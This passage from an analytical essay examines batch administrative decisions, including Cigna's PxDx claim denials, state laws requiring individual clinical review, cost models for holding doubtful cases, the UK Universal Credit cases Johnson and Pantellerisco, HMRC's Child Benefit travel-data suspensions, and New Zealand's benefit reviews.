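Some decisions also involve more judgement than others. The Fines Act separately lets the agency skip licence sanctions because of a debtor's personal circumstances. Emmett and Pulsford thought officials using this power had to remain free to consider what was unique about each case, and Revenue NSW handled those cases manually. The law on other state debts gave officials a general discretion over whether to issue an order, and the Ombudsman had serious doubts about batch approval under that law, even with a delegate in place. Deciding under a benefit rule whether someone had "good cause" for missing an appointment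 is closer to these examples than to enforcing an unpaid fine.

Batch decisions are easiest to justify when they are favourable and follow fixed rules. If 5,000 people qualify for renewal on undisputed records, approving them together gives each of them what they would have asked for, and none needs a chance to object. The agency still has reason to check a sample for mistakes. Rejecting 5,000 claims together is harder to justify, because each claimant may have a different explanation that the official overlooks.

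### Cigna's batch denials

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", used by the private US health insurer Cigna, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The system compared the test or treatment on a medical bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. If they matched, the system could pay the claim automatically. If they did not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. A denial meant that Cigna would not pay the bill.

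Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials, without opening the patients' files.

The average does not prove that the doctors never thought about the denials. Someone could spend an hour deciding that a test is pointless for a certain diagnosis, then reject a thousand matching claims in a minute. Sexton and Heger's argument for batching fines would support that approach if the diagnosis code determined whether a test was necessary, but medical necessity usually depends on more than the code. One patient in the investigation, himself a doctor, received a bill for about $350 after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test. An outside reviewer later found the test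 necessary because his medical history showed a risk of bone fractures, which a comparison of two codes could not have revealed.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that most of the claims PxDx reviewed were paid automatically, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who had to pay for one test may well hesitate before the next. The main criticism, that doctors signed medical judgements they had not made, applies whether or not PxDx used AI.

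In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised that a doctor would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that PxDx had made that decision instead. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case but let the patients proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. The court considered only whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if true, and did not decide how the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims.

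The two cases raise the same problem of proof, but Cigna's records included times. An average of 1.2 seconds is the kind of evidence that Sexton and Heger thought a challenger would need, and the Ombudsman had no comparable evidence about the delegates at Revenue NSW. An agency that wants to show that its officials really consider a batch could record how long they spend on it, which files they open and how often they remove a case.

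### Laws requiring individual clinical review

Several US states have since passed laws on how insurers refuse care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and may not base its findings only on data about groups of patients. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment, so Cigna's argument about timing would not exempt a system like PxDx.

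Maryland passed a law in 2025 that closely resembles California's. A Texas law from the same year bars automated systems from making all or part of an adverse decision. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, regulates the doctor's work instead of the software. A medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

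Arizona's duty to review each denial individually addresses batch denial more directly than a ban on decisions by software. It rules out a single click for fifty patients, whether a computer or a clerk prepared the list. Under a ban on software decisions, an insurer could still argue that its doctor made the decision by clicking, which is close to what Revenue NSW said about its delegates.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, similarly require insurers to consider the individual patient when deciding medical necessity. CMS told insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help with a decision, but that an algorithm would not comply if it relied on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history and doctor's notes. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so the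 new state protections exclude many Americans with coverage through a job.

These laws make denials slower and more expensive, which is partly their purpose. An insurer can still approve claims automatically, so only denials require the extra work. But none of the four state laws sets a minimum time for a review. A doctor who opens each file for a few seconds and then accepts the software's suggestion might appear to comply, and a patient would need the insurer's internal records to show otherwise.

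## How a whole cohort can block the investigation of doubtful cases

Making an official look at every case achieves little if the official cannot act on one case alone. Suppose Lorna Pike's supervisor knows about the hotel's faulty wage report but can only release all 6,000 results or hold them all. The supervisor will probably release them, including the forty doubtful cases, and that may well be the right decision given those options.

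Looking for doubtful cases is worth an official's time only if the findings could change what happens next. If a batch with forty doubtful cases is approved just as a clean one would be, the official has no reason to look for them. Recording doubts could even get the official into trouble, because it leaves evidence that they spotted a problem and approved the batch anyway.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight of software agents that act on a person's behalf has to work "at the right granularity". It cites Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt high-risk systems. An official who can only stop the whole batch can interrupt the system but has no practical way to intervene in Pike's case.

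### When a full hold is worth it

A hypothetical benefits office in Britain is about to send out 10,000 payments. Staff doubt 40 of them because those claimants reported a change in rent that never reached the payment system. In the past, one in four such doubts has been right. Catching a wrong payment before it goes out avoids about £600 of harm, either to a tenant who would have fallen into debt or to the public, who would not have got the money back. The expected gain from checking one doubtful case is therefore a quarter of £600, or £150. Waiting for the check costs each person about £10 on average, mostly in overdraft charges and borrowing.

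Call the number of cases *N*, the number of doubtful cases *d*, the expected gain from checking a doubtful case *g*, and the cost of waiting *w*. Holding the whole batch gains *d* × *g* and costs *N* × *w*, so it pays only if

*d* × *g* > *N* × *w*, which is the same as *d*/*N* > *w*/*g*.

Holding one doubtful case gains *g* and costs *w*, so it pays whenever *g* > *w*. The size of the batch makes no difference.

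| Action | Gain from checks | Cost of waiting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Hold all 10,000 | £6,000 | £100,000 | −£94,000 |
| Hold only the 40 | £6,000 | £400 | £5,600 |

Here *w*/*g* is £10 divided by £150, or 6.7%. The office would need 667 doubtful cases to justify holding the whole cohort, but it has 40, or 0.4%. An official who can only hold or release the whole cohort should therefore release it, even though each of the 40 doubtful cases is worth checking.

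The result depends on how long the hold lasts. If staff could settle all forty doubtful cases within an hour, waiting might cost only 50p a person, and a full hold would gain £1,000. Holding just the forty would still gain much more, at £5,980.

Whether holding a run is worthwhile also depends on how the office groups its cases. Suppose it sends the payments in twenty runs of 500. If the forty doubtful cases all fall in one run, they make up 8% of it, and holding that run gains £1,000. If they are spread evenly, each run has two, or 0.4%, the same share as in the whole cohort. Revenue NSW avoided the problem by letting staff take individual cases out of a run.

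### What a random sample can find

The example assumes that staff already know which forty cases are doubtful. If they do not, the office might check a random sample of 100 payments before releasing the rest. Each payment drawn has a 99.6% chance of not being one of the forty, so the chance of missing all forty is roughly 0.996^100, or 67%. The sample includes at least one doubtful case only about a third of the time, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Only ten of the forty payments are wrong, so the chance that the sample includes a wrong one is about one in ten.

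The office would need a bigger sample, of about 720 payments, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the forty. Even that sample would contain only three of them on average, and the other thirty-seven would go out unchecked.

Sampling is better for deciding whether to hold the whole batch. If a careful check of 100 random payments finds no doubtful cases, the office can be about 95% confident that such cases make up less than 3% of the batch. That is well under the 6.7% that would justify a full hold. But 3% of 10,000 is 300 people, so there may still be people the office needs to help even if the sample is clean.

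*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system that handled eleven health-insurance appeals about whether to authorise treatment. It released five clear decisions, subject to a 10% sample, and held six for a person to review before they took effect. Reasons for holding a case included possible neurological harm and a conflict over what the regulations required. Eleven cases are too few to show how often the system would miss a mistake. In the benefits office, a 10% sample alone would catch an average of four of the forty doubtful cases, so the office would depend on specific warning signs to find the rest.

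### Review time and unequal hardship

Checks also take staff time. If each one costs *c*, holding a single case is worthwhile only when *g* is greater than *w* + *c*. Suppose a check takes an hour and a half and staff time costs £20 an hour. Each check then costs £30, and holding the forty cases gains £4,400 instead of £5,600. The ability to hold single cases is of little use if staff cannot tell which ones are doubtful, because they must then check all 10,000, which costs £300,000 on top of the £100,000 cost of waiting.

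Changing the software so that it can hold single cases also costs money. If the office sends a similar batch every month and gains £4,400 each time, it gains £52,800 a year, and a £200,000 change would pay for itself in just under four years. With only four doubtful cases a month, it would take nearly forty years.

A low average cost of waiting can hide serious hardship. Suppose a delay would cost 9,900 people £5 each, and the other hundred, who have rent due and no savings, £505 each. The average is still £10. If a doubtful payment belongs to one of the hundred, holding it costs more than the £150 the check is expected to gain, so the office should pay now and check afterwards. A doubtful payment to anyone else is worth holding. A full hold ignores this difference, and holding only the forty doubtful payments would also be too crude if the office didn't consider who would suffer hardship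 from the delay.

Evidence from Universal Credit, the UK's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, suggests that waiting can cause lasting harm. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that campaigns for more generous benefits, reports in *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) that the five-week wait for a first payment is a major cause of debt and food bank use. It also reports that nearly a third of households on Universal Credit are repaying an advance, which helps with the first month's bills but reduces later payments. An office that measured only the length of the wait would therefore underestimate the harm it does.

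### A batch of terminations

If the 10,000 results are terminations instead of payments, people keep their benefits during a hold and the public pays for the delay. Suppose a one-week hold costs £75 a case, mostly in payments to people who no longer qualify. As before, staff doubt forty cases and expect one in four of them to be wrong. A wrongful termination causes £3,000 of harm, through rent arrears or missed medical treatment, so the expected gain from checking a doubtful case is £750.

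A full hold now breaks even only if 10% of the cases are doubtful. It would gain £30,000 and cost £750,000. Holding only the forty doubtful cases would cost £3,000, for a net gain of £27,000. The true costs are slightly lower, because the people whose terminations were wrong were owed the week's money anyway.

An official who could only release or hold the whole batch would again release it, but different people would be harmed. Releasing a batch of payments spares thousands of claimants a delay but lets a few wrong payments through, whereas releasing a batch of terminations saves public money by cutting off ten people who still qualify.

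One could object that a pound matters more to someone with no other income than to the government, which was roughly the majority's view in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. In this example, a full hold would break even only if the claimants' losses counted 25 times as heavily as public money. People would disagree about whether to accept a figure that high, but they could all support holding the forty cases.

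### Faults that every case shares

A full hold makes sense when the reason for doubt applies to every case. Suppose a clerk suspects that the payment file has slipped by a row, so that each person would receive the next person's money. If the clerk is right, nearly all 10,000 payments are wrong. If each mistake would do £600 of harm and waiting still costs £10 per case, a full hold is worthwhile when the chance that the rows have slipped is more than one in sixty.

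Checking also takes much less time when cases share a fault. The clerk can settle the question for the whole batch in minutes by comparing a few names and amounts with the original records, whereas forty separate doubts about rent might need forty phone calls.

Sometimes the shared fault is a rule or data match that should not exist. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses *Barry v. Lyon*, a US food assistance case in which an automated match unlawfully imposed a condition beyond the federal requirements. The remedy was to remove the match. Reviewing cases individually would not have helped if the reviewers had applied the same condition.

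Other shared causes affect people unevenly. *Due Process on Hold* contrasts the unlawful match with an overloaded call centre, where applicants lose food assistance because they cannot get a required interview, whether or not they qualify. The poor service affects every caller, but only some fail to get through. The agency cannot fix this by deleting one rule, and it has to find out what happened to each applicant it refused.

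An agency should stop only the cases that share the fault, which may be fewer than the whole batch. The hotel's report affects Pike and thirty-nine others, so it gives no reason to hold the other 5,960 cases. In the Medicaid household error of 2023, states that suspended renewals had to do so for every household with more than one member, or for all households if they could not identify those.

### Telling shared errors from individual ones

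An official who finds one wrong case often cannot tell at first whether others are wrong too. A sensible first step is to trace the wrong fact back to where it entered the system and count the other cases that used the same source. A mistyped leaving date affects one person, but the wrong table of benefit rates may affect the whole programme.

The official can then test the suspected cause by checking for other errors it would have produced. If a column in the hotel's report slipped by a row, the people listed just above and below Pike should also have the wrong Social Security numbers. If their numbers are right, someone probably made a mistake with Pike's entry alone.

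Another test is to correct the suspected fault in a copy of the system, rerun the whole batch and compare the results. The number of results that change is a rough measure of how many people the fault affects. This works for a missing record or a faulty rule if the agency knows what the correct version should be.

Comparing a batch with earlier ones can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. If the refusal rate jumps from 5% to 12% overnight and neither the law nor the type of applicant has changed, the agency should look for a shared cause before it releases anything. But a fault present from the start causes no jump, and the effect of a small fault can be lost among ordinary fluctuations. Forty wrong refusals would raise the rate in Pike's batch of 6,000 by only 0.7 percentage points.

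A random sample has the same weakness. If a shared fault affects 5% of the cases, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include an affected case, but it could easily miss a fault that affects only forty people. None of these tests will reveal a rule that misstates the law if the reviewers trust the rule. Someone has to compare the rule with the law itself, as the error in Illinois's Medicaid system showed.

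### The cost of exceptions: *Johnson*

An agency may agree with all of this and still object that exceptions cost too much to build. The UK government twice made versions of this argument in court about Universal Credit, which 6.3 million families receive (Institute for Fiscal Studies, *Universal credit review*, 2026). The cases concerned a rule that worked for most people but predictably went wrong for some, so the dispute was over changing the rule for a group, not pausing individual payments.

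Software calculates each Universal Credit award monthly. Each month, called an assessment period, starts on the same day of the month as the person's first day of entitlement, usually the date of the claim. Most employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The software counts the wages received in the period and adjusts the award, usually without any official making a decision.

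The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned four working mothers. One of them, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month as a school dinner lady. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period began on the last day of the month. When the last day of the month fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her wages arrived early, just before the old period ended. The software then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

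Johnson lost money overall because her high awards did not make up for her low ones. She could earn a monthly "work allowance", £192 in 2018, before DWP reduced her award by 63p for every further pound. With one wage in each of two months, DWP would have deducted 63% of the £280 above the allowance twice, or £352.80 in all. With both wages in one month, it deducted 63% of £752, or £473.76, because she could use only one allowance. She never got the £121 difference back. In 2018 someone with her dates missed the allowance in four periods, which fits her estimate that she lost about £500 a year.

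The fluctuations did more damage than one would expect from the total. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, received over £1,000 in some months and as little as £55 in another. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, relied on food banks and told the court that she had twice attempted suicide. Claire Woods turned down a promotion because receiving the higher wage twice in one period would have ended her award for that month. She later took less skilled work with employers whose paydays did not cause this problem.

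The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants, though neither side had a firm figure. DWP accepted that the result was arbitrary and that no policy required it. It argued that the system needed simple rules and automatic calculation, and that an exception would be expensive. One official said a rebuild would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum at £7.35 million, not counting savings that DWP would lose through delay. Correcting one claimant's award by hand would take about an hour and a half.

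These figures are less daunting when compared with the number of people affected. Correcting 85,000 awards once would take 127,500 hours, or about £2.6 million of staff time at £20 an hour. If all of those claimants qualified for the £192 allowance, losing it once would cost them £10.3 million in total. The court did not make this comparison, and the result would be very different if the rebuild really cost hundreds of millions. But it shows why the cost of an exception is hard to judge without knowing how many people need it and how often.

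The Court of Appeal accepted part of DWP's case. It rejected a lower court's view that the regulations already allowed officials to adjust the wages they counted, because this could have required individual judgements about bonuses, commissions and many other kinds of irregular pay, and Parliament had intended the calculation to be automatic.

It nevertheless ruled that DWP had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception for these claimants. The test for irrationality in English law is very hard to meet, since it requires that no reasonable minister could have struck the balance that way. The problem was common and predictable, it did serious harm that the claimants could not avoid, and it discouraged work, which Universal Credit was supposed to encourage.

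The court rejected the cost argument because much of DWP's evidence assumed that the only alternative to the existing rule was a return to calculating awards by hand. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, saw a narrower solution in which the software would identify people whose payday fell at the end of their assessment period and, if two similar wages arrived in one period, move the second into the next. Weekends and bank holidays are known years in advance. DWP had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer", and officials designing the system in 2012 had told a minister that it might be able to flag unusual changes in earnings.

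She did not accept that DWP could refuse to help this group just because other people with irregular wages would be harder to help. The judges were not software engineers, so they had to infer from this evidence that a solution was feasible. DWP's estimates ranged from £7.35 million to hundreds of millions, which gave the judges reason to be sceptical.

### Four-weekly pay: *Pantellerisco*

The government won the next case, *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), in the Court of Appeal. Sharon Pantellerisco worked sixteen hours a week as a paid carer for her grandmother. She earned £8.21 an hour, the national living wage at the time, and her employer paid her every four weeks.

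The benefit cap limited Pantellerisco's benefits to £1,666.67 a month. The cap does not apply to people who earn at least as much in an assessment period as someone working sixteen hours a week at the national living wage. The regulations convert this to a monthly figure by multiplying a week's pay by 52 and dividing by 12, which came to about £569. Pantellerisco worked enough hours, but she was paid £525 every four weeks. In eleven assessment periods out of twelve she received one payment, fell £44 short and lost about £490 of benefit. In the twelfth she received two payments, so the cap did not apply.

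Nobody knew how many other claimants had the same problem. CPAG, which supported her case, estimated that 124,000 parents on the national living wage or less worked sixteen hours a week. In a survey of employers, 14.5% used a four-weekly pay cycle for at least some staff, and 20% did in traditionally low-paid sectors. But these figures do not show how many of those parents were paid every four weeks, received Universal Credit and had an award above the cap. The court said only that the number must be substantial.

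A High Court judge ruled for Pantellerisco, largely by following *Johnson*. He thought her case was even stronger because she lost money in eleven months of the year, not just a few. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, wrote that the two cases were only superficially similar.

The claimants in *Johnson* were paid monthly, as the designers of Universal Credit had expected, but an early payday sometimes put their wages in the wrong month. Moving those wages to the correct month restored the intended result. Pantellerisco's wages had arrived on the right day, but her pay cycle did not match the calendar month on which the whole system depended. To help her, DWP would have had to treat her as having received money that had not yet arrived, or replace the earnings test with a test of hours worked. Her barrister proposed the hours test,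 which ministers had deliberately abandoned when they created Universal Credit.

The difficulty of automating a solution was a secondary reason. DWP had explained only in general terms why counting money before it arrived would cause problems, for example for people with several jobs or changing hours. The court thought this was enough, because both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations and judges are reluctant to overturn decisions about welfare policy. DWP had lost in *Johnson* despite giving much more detail about costs. The cases differed mainly in how far a solution would depart from the policy, not in how much it would cost.

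In *Pantellerisco*, the court left the decision to the government but said it very much hoped that DWP would find a workable solution. It did not find that the claimant's problem was unimportant or that leaving it alone was the best choice, so the case is weak evidence that exceptions are too expensive.

Hall suggests what may be a simpler solution in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now*, an article for CPAG. DWP could keep counting wages when they arrive but lower the earnings threshold to the least that someone working sixteen hours a week would receive in any assessment period. At 2019 rates that would have been £525, which Pantellerisco earned in every period. The court did not consider this option. One objection is that people paid monthly could then escape the cap by working slightly less than fifteen hours a week. That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing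 a £490 penalty, though DWP would need to know how many people would gain in each of these ways.

### After the two judgments

In November 2020, within five months of *Johnson*, DWP changed the rules so that it could move a monthly wage into a different assessment period if two had arrived in one. At first staff did this by hand and relied largely on claimants to report the problem. The minister responsible explained that a manual process was possible only because DWP expected few cases.

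The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) estimated that the issue affected less than 1% of working claimants. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 85,000. DWP had told the court that about half of 6.5 million households would be in work once Universal Credit was fully introduced, and 1% of those would be about 32,500. The estimates may have counted different groups or periods. HMRC had also improved its guidance to employers on which payday to report, which could have reduced the number of problematic early payments.

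The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) include letters in which the committee, which scrutinises benefit regulations, asked DWP to publish how many people should receive a correction and what percentage of them did. These figures might have settled the matter, but the minister replied that DWP did not have them. DWP also had no plans for a formal review of the change. A claimant who did not notice the double wage, or did not know that DWP could move it, might go without the money.

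In August 2021 DWP began using software to detect double monthly wages automatically. This supports the court's view that the system could recognise at least some of these cases without a complete rebuild. But Hall wrote in October 2022 that CPAG was still hearing from claimants whom the software had missed, some of them repeatedly. The software seemed to have more trouble when a wage belonged in the following period than when it belonged in the previous one. Staff still appeared to make the corrections by hand after the software found a case. CPAG hears mainly from people with problems, so its reports don't show how often the software missed cases.

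The new regulations did not cover earlier months. One claimant won a separate appeal, *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), in which the Upper Tribunal set aside four decisions from 2020 and told DWP to remake them lawfully.

Pantellerisco's case ended in August 2022, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal. By then she had changed jobs and was paid monthly, so the cap no longer applied to her. Other claimants could not necessarily switch to monthly pay. Later attempts to rely on *Johnson* have also met resistance. CPAG's *R (Caine) v Department for Work and Pensions* describes a High Court ruling that DWP could keep using a 52-week formula for rent, even though it left some weekly tenants with a shortfall. The judge found that the formula was consistent and simple, and that most tenants made 52 payments in most years.

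People paid every four weeks still have difficulties even if the benefit cap does not affect them, because once a year they receive two wage payments in one assessment period and their award may fall sharply or disappear. *A better fit* (Hadfield and Ruddick-Trentmann, 2025), a briefing for the charity Citizens Advice, found that the monthly calculation still did not suit many workers with non-monthly or changing pay. *Listen and learn*, from the think tank the Resolution Foundation, proposed letting claimants choose between monthly and four-weekly assessment, which would require structural changes to the system. A cheaper proposal was to warn people in their online accounts that their next payment was likely to be lower. That would give someone like Pantellerisco time to prepare for the month with two paydays, but it would not restore the £490 she lost in each of the other eleven months.

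## Suspending a whole cohort first and checking afterwards

An agency can stop payments that people already rely on, for everyone who shares a warning sign, and restart them one by one as it clears each case. HMRC, the UK tax authority, did this in 2025 to 23,794 families receiving Child Benefit because airline records suggested that the parent had left the country. About 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled, according to a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

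HMRC could stop or continue each family's payments separately, so it did not face the all-or-nothing choice that can prevent a supervisor from holding forty doubtful cases. It chose to stop all the payments before asking any of the families a question.

### The 2024 pilot

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains in its investigation *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) why payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but a family may leave without telling HMRC, which may have no contact with them between the first claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday.

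For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the UK for twelve weeks or longer. The airline records showed who planned to fly, so they included people who cancelled at the last minute. They left out ferries and trains, so a claimant who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. HMRC knew about these problems and treated a match only as a reason to make enquiries.

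Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked the claimants up in HMRC's payroll records. If a UK employer had paid someone during or after the supposed absence, that person probably still lived in the country. This check removed 527 people, or 12%, from the matches, and their payments continued. It could not help people who were self-employed or out of work.

HMRC then opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible. Even this more careful version of the process therefore stopped payments to the other 1,411, who were entitled to them.

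HMRC considered the pilot a success. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments, and that a full programme would save £14 for every pound spent. The government usually expects at least £3.

### Dropping the payroll check

Fifteen investigators ran the pilot, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the larger rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes some judgement because, for example, a company pension can appear in the records of someone who no longer lives in the UK. HMRC decided the check was too complicated for the temporary staff to do at the start and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

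Staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. The National Audit Office found that no senior official had overall responsibility for the programme and that nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. HMRC's chief executive gave MPs a slightly different explanation in January 2026, saying that the aim was to streamline the process as it expanded and that the judgement had been wrong (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

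Two other changes made things worse for claimants. Anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area (the EU and a few of its neighbours) now received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC had not tested. HMRC believes most of the claimants were in this group. The Home Office data also covered absences over the previous five years instead of twelve months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

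With the longer period, HMRC was asking about trips people had taken years earlier. Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee, had to prove he lived in Britain because of a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. Pilbrow told his story in The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. The site also reported cases of parents who had never left, including a woman who missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

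HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August and early September 2025, then quickly increased the number. By mid-October, a rise in phone calls had made it clear that something was wrong. But in the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, the most in any week of the rollout and more than in the entire pilot. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff made each suspension. But HMRC had removed the check most likely to give staff a reason not to suspend, so they had little evidence besides the travel match. Having a person decide every case therefore gave claimants little protection.

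### Restoring the payments

From the end of October, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check and applied it to everyone whose payments it had stopped. By mid-November this had restored payments to 5,327 people without their having to prove anything. The check was less thorough than the original and tended to favour the claimant, but HMRC got it working within weeks, so the staffing problem hardly justified starting without a payroll check.

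HMRC also let people confirm by phone that they were eligible, without sending documents, and gave them four more weeks to respond. It apologised and backdated the payments it restored. It had completed 76% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Roughly 1,000 eligible families were left waiting into the new year. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long the average family had gone without payments.

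Only 51 people had received compensation by April 2026, a total of £3,200. HMRC cited this and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. The compensation figures are weak evidence of how much harm the suspensions did, because people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and many may not have thought a claim was worth the trouble.

### How many families were eligible

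Early figures made the programme look much less accurate than it was. In January 2026 HMRC told the Treasury Committee that it had confirmed just under 5% of the cases as non-compliant, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said this was "a lot of pain to have gone through". HMRC expected the final figure to be between 30% and 50%, and by late July the confirmed share was 39%.

The figure rose because cases where someone did not reply took longer to settle. A parent still in the UK could settle the matter with a phone call, but when someone did not reply, HMRC waited for the deadline to pass before ending the claim. Its count of ineligible cases went from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. HMRC also had to revise its earlier numbers. It had told MPs that 17,048 people were confirmed eligible by the end of December, but the table in Marks's letter gives 12,800.

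Many of the people HMRC counts as ineligible probably never answered. Most of them may well have moved abroad, but the same category would include parents who had moved house within the UK or found the form too daunting to complete. By July the count had fallen to 9,300, as some claimants successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

The pilot's 61% and the rollout's 39% are not directly comparable. The pilot's figure leaves out people cleared by the payroll check, because HMRC never opened enquiries into them, while the rollout's figure includes them. The National Audit Office used figures from April 2026 to recalculate both as a share of all matches HMRC investigated.

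| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people it cleared. The move changed whether those people lost their money first. HMRC thinks the share fell because it let people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to establish. Some ineligible people may have got through, but the pilot may equally have cut off some entitled parents who could not produce the documents it required. The longer period of travel data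 could also have brought in weaker matches.

If HMRC had done the payroll check first, the table shows that 5,327 families would have kept their payments. Another 8,829 eligible families would still have lost theirs, because the check did not clear them. HMRC could have protected them only by asking them before it stopped their payments.

### Northern Ireland

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them, or 90%, eligible. This happened because many people there fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, where nobody checks passports. Maria, a Belfast mother who spoke to The Detail under a changed name, had flown from Belfast to Italy for a short break and returned this way. HMRC wrote to tell her it had no record of her return.

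Officials told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. It seems doubtful that this was too few. If 90% of those people were eligible, as in the rollout, that would have been 126 people, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate. Analysing the Northern Ireland cases separately would probably have revealed a difference that large, and an official who knew the area could have predicted it without any data.

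### The second rollout

HMRC started again in March 2026, and it now writes to claimants first and gives them a month to reply while their payments continue. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and allows another month before it decides. Most people who answer the first letter should therefore never lose a payment.

HMRC has moved the payroll check back to the start. It also excludes claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the supposed absence. At first it excluded every traveller from Northern Ireland, but it included those who had gone to other countries again after finding they were about as likely to be ineligible as claimants elsewhere in the UK. The Home Office data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and the first form is much shorter.

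For the first weeks HMRC limited itself to 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked all of the work. HMRC raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, more than twice what those limits would have allowed, so it must have sped up considerably.

Marks reported that almost half of the first 650 or so completed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and presented this as a sign that the programme was still finding many ineligible claims. The two figures again have different denominators, because the second rollout leaves out people cleared by the payroll check. Without them, about 49% of the first rollout's cases were ineligible too. The new figure may still rise, because eligible people tend to answer first and more than 3,000 HMRC enquiries were still open. It is too early to tell whether the new process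 selects people more accurately, but it is clearly less harmful to those it selects by mistake.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had expected £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, and Marks now expects the longer-term savings to be lower than planned. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering looking further back for absences, while excluding any from before the family's claim began.

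### New Zealand's annual reviews

New Zealand suspended payments on even less evidence. Since March 2026, its Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has had to check at least once every 52 weeks that people on certain benefits still qualify. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* says the checks cover about 330,000 people a year. MSD suspends payments to anyone who fails to confirm their circumstances in time, so the only evidence against the people in this cohort is that their review date passed without a reply.

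The ministry fell behind with the paperwork and stopped payments to people who had already sent what it asked for. Officials had assumed that many people would use the online form and that most of those forms would need little or no attention from staff, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* reports that Tom Evison, 84, received a letter on 25 July warning that his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances by 28 July. He had already visited his local service centre.

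The ministry could not say how many people this affected or for how long, because the information was in individual files. It said it had resumed and backdated all the payments (News Wire, *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut*, 2026). Nobody can calculate what share of the suspended people were entitled without knowing which of them had replied.

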